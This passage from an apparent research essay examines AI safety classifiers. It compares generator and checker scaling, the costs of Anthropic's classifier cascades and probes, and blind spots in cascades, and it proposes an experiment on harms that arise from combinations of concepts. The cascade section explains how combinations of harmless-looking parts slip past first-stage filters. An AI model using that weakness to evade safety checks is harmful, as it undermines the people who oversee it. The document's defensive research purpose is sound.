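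The task in *EMBGuard* (2026) is closer to interaction harm because it concerns robots and other agents that act in physical surroundings, where the danger of an action often depends on what is nearby. After specialized training, guards with fewer than five billion parameters detected risks about as well as much larger commercial models, or better. Size had more effect on how well a model described the hazard than on whether it detected one. A small guard might therefore raise an alarm correctly without being able to explain which combination caused it.

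None of these studies compares two sizes of the same guard on combined harm. The closest comparison is in Barrios and Barrios, where Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 21 percentage points more of the dangerous scenes than Claude Sonnet 5.5, a lower model in Anthropic's range. Sonnet passed only about two percentage points more of the safe scenes, so a different threshold is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The more capable model seems to be better at this task, but Anthropic doesn't publish the models' sizes, and the two may also differ in training.

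### Generating and checking as models grow

Researchers have studied size more systematically in mathematics, where a language model can write an answer and then judge whether an answer is correct. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, had models write 128 answers to each question, check them and discard those that failed the check. If $J$ is the share of correct answers before filtering and $J'$ the share afterwards, the gain from checking is

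$$J'-J,\qquad\text{or, relative to the remaining room for improvement,}\qquad \frac{J'-J}{1-J}.$$

The researchers call this gain the generation-verification gap. Unlike the generator-classifier gap, it is larger when the checker is better.

Suppose filtering raises a weak model from 60% correct to 70%, and a strong model from 90% to 93%. The absolute gain shrinks from 10 points to three, but the relative gain, meaning the share of errors removed, rises from 25% to 30%. On two collections of maths problems, Song and colleagues found that with some ways of checking answers, the relative gain rose steadily with the computation used in pretraining, while the absolute gain showed no clear trend. The smallest models usually gained nothing from checking their own work.

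This is evidence against the idea that checking must fall behind generation as models grow, at least when the same model does both. When the researchers changed the size of only one model, a larger checker increased the gain and a larger generator reduced it. A company that upgrades its generator but keeps its old filter should therefore expect the gain to shrink.

Part of that reduction is unavoidable, because a stronger generator makes fewer mistakes for the checker to remove. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by measuring the share of wrong answers that a checker rejects. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths answers from Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Wrong answers from weak models often contradicted themselves, while those from strong models made an early mistake and reasoned consistently from it.

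A larger checker helped little in the hardest cases. When the generator was strong, GPT-4o improved the results barely more than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, and neither helped much. On problems of medium difficulty, however, models that solved the problems better were also clearly better at checking answers.

The drop from 68% to 17% in the maths result may not carry over to harmful pictures. Wrong answers are failures of the generator, and they become subtler as generators improve. But a generator that draws a syringe beside white powder has succeeded at its task, and a better one draws both objects more clearly, which should make them easier to identify. The maths result is more relevant to a generator trained to avoid harm, since the violations that remain may be the subtle ones. For example, OpenAI's two checks caught a smaller share of violations when the image model reasoned before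 drawing.

### Checking can come first

Tests on facts give stronger evidence that models are not generally better at generating answers than at judging them. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a fictional disease, then asked each model to supply the answer or judge a proposed one.

Every model learned to judge answers before it could produce them. This gap usually closed with enough training, and closed faster in larger models, but in one small model it never fully closed. After further training on unrelated facts, the models lost the ability to produce the answers much faster than the ability to recognize them.

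Current commercial models followed the same pattern on real facts. For poorly documented events, such as old lottery draws, they could neither give the correct answer nor judge whether an answer was correct. For events with more coverage, they could judge answers but not give them, and for well-documented events they could do both. If combinations of concepts work this way, the generator-classifier gap should start near zero, become negative as data increases, and then return towards zero.

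They may not, because the questions in these tests name the fact to be judged, while a safety classifier has to detect the relevant combination by itself.

In one experiment, judging did lag behind generating. After Davidson and colleagues trained the models on a new answer to an old question, they supplied only the new answer but accepted both as correct. The training data included no statement that the old answer had become wrong. A classifier might similarly keep accepting a pair that a new meme has made offensive, unless its developers explicitly label that pair as harmful.

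### Why filters are small

A filter has to check every request, and nearly all of them are harmless. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, the company pays for 1,000 checks for a chance to catch one. A filter that needed as much computation as the generator would double the cost of the service and might also make users wait longer for answers.

Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's 2025 classifier system had an overhead of 23% and refused 0.38% of production traffic. Their paper compares four designs and gives computation relative to their version of the older system.

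| Design | Relative computation (%) | Production traffic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for the request and the answer | 100 | 0.073 |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038 |
| Small classifier first, larger one for suspicious exchanges | 27.8 | 0.036 |
| Probe first, then a classifier combined with the probe | 3.5 | 0.050 |

If the older system added 23%, the newest adds about 0.8%, which agrees with Anthropic's own figure of about 1%.

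Most of the saving comes from a cascade, in which a cheap classifier decides what a more expensive one will read. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 method for finding objects in pictures, which quickly rejected most regions and spent its effort on the unclear ones. If the first stage costs $c_1$ per exchange, the second costs $c_2$, and the first passes on a share $e$, the average cost is

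$$c_1+e\,c_2.$$

In Anthropic's first cascade, the small classifier used about a third as much compute as the larger one and passed on about 10% of traffic. The cascade therefore used about $0.33+0.10=0.43$ times the compute of running the larger classifier on all traffic, and the small classifier accounted for about 77% of that. The probe that replaced the small classifier adds almost no compute, because it reuses activations that Claude computes anyway, and it passes on 5.5% of traffic. This reduces the total to about 0.055, roughly an eighth as much. For a comparable open model, the researchers estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token and a small separate classifier needs eight billion.

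A classifier that adds little computation can still perform well. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, the probe did better than the small classifier and almost as well as a classifier three times as large as the small one. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports that a probe with 12.6 million parameters reached an F1 score of 82.7 on BeaverTails, a standard safety test, compared with 74.7 for a 7-billion-parameter guard model. But the probe reads the internal states of an 8-billion-parameter model, so it relies on far more computation than its own size suggests. Neither paper tested new combinations of concepts, and the probes that Wang and colleagues studied had mostly learned phrasing.

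The cascade creates a particular risk of missing interaction harm. A first stage that responds mainly to alarming words or objects will miss combinations whose parts look harmless, so they never reach the second stage, which is better able to connect the parts. If the first stage sends 80% of harmful combinations to the second, and the second catches 95% of those, the system catches 76%. Even a perfect second stage couldn't raise that above 80%.

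### What reasoning gains

A guard can use more computation by reasoning in writing before it gives a verdict. For checking maths answers, Song and colleagues found that written reasoning was more dependable than a quick verdict, and that quick verdicts sometimes made the results of medium-sized models worse. But for one model with 1.5 billion parameters, the quick verdict raised accuracy by 5.3 points, while two kinds of written check raised it by 1.3 and 2.8. Keeping only answers that passed all three checks raised it by 7.6 points. For a 72-billion-parameter model in the same family, each check raised accuracy by between 2.1 and 2.5 points, and all three together raised it by 3.7.

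Reasoning can also cause false alarms. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, the checker often solved the problem itself and compared answers. When it wrongly rejected a correct answer to a hard problem, its own solution contained a mistake 39% of the time. A safety guard can make a similar error by inferring a connection that doesn't exist, as MiShield did when it mistook green objects in a crate for a landmine.

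In safety tasks, step-by-step prompting helped open models with harmful memes but usually made judgements worse in *SG-Bench*. Neither result shows how much a current safety classifier trained to reason would benefit from doing so on new combinations of concepts.

How much compute and time a guard's reasoning adds overall depends on how much of the traffic it checks. A model needs roughly two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes. A guard that reads a 500-token exchange and writes 200 tokens of reasoning therefore uses about 40% more operations than one that writes a single word, and it takes longer because it writes one token at a time. If a probe forwards only 5% of traffic to the guard, the average added compute and delay are small, but the guard can't catch anything the probe misses.

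Generators also benefit from extra computation, for example when a language model first rewrites the prompt. More computation per input could therefore widen the gap if the generator uses it, or narrow the gap if the classifier does.

### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive experiment would train generators and classifiers on the same data, hold out the same combinations, and increase the scale of both together. None of the studies described so far does this. Uselis and colleagues trained only recognition models, and Sethi and colleagues trained only generators. Combining their designs would give most of what is needed:

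1. **Material.** Use synthetic scenes in which the researchers know every object, attribute and relation. To include judgement, give the objects hidden properties and forbid certain pairs of properties in certain relations, for example anything flammable touching anything hot. Training should reveal each object's properties and the rule, so that the correct verdict on a held-out pair can be worked out.
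2. **Training.** Give both sides the same pictures and full descriptions, with similar numbers of parameters and equal training computation. Train a second set of classifiers on safe and unsafe labels alone, to measure how much of any gap comes from poorer labels.
3. **Scale.** Vary the number of pictures, the coverage, the model size and the computation per decision separately. Coverage should change while the number of pictures stays fixed, and the other way round.
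4. **False alarms.** Set each classifier's threshold on separate harmless scenes so that it wrongly flags 1% of them, and repeat the test at 0.1%. The scenes must include the same objects in permitted relations. At 0.1%, even 10,000 harmless scenes would give only about ten false alarms, so the test needs more than that.
5. **Scoring.** Report how often the generator realizes the held-out combinations, how often the classifier identifies them, and how often it flags them. Report success on single concepts too, because small differences there multiply in larger combinations.

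The experiment should hold out hundreds of combinations and repeat each training run several times. If the standard deviation across combinations is 30 points, the standard error is 1.5 points with 400 held-out combinations and 6 points with 25. The task should also be hard enough that neither the generator nor the classifier gets close to 100%, because scores near that limit would shrink the gap whatever its cause.

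If the gap disappeared when the generator and classifier were trained with the same coverage and descriptions, training would be the cause. A gap in identification that remained at every model size would be good evidence of a structural gap, and one that widened as both models grew would support the most worrying version of the hypothesis. If the classifier identified the combinations but failed to flag them, the problem would be judgement.

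A small version of this comparison would take little compute. Sethi and colleagues trained most of their small models on a single graphics card and have released the code that generates their pictures. Training classifiers of the same size on those pictures would be enough to compare identification with realization on the same held-out combinations.
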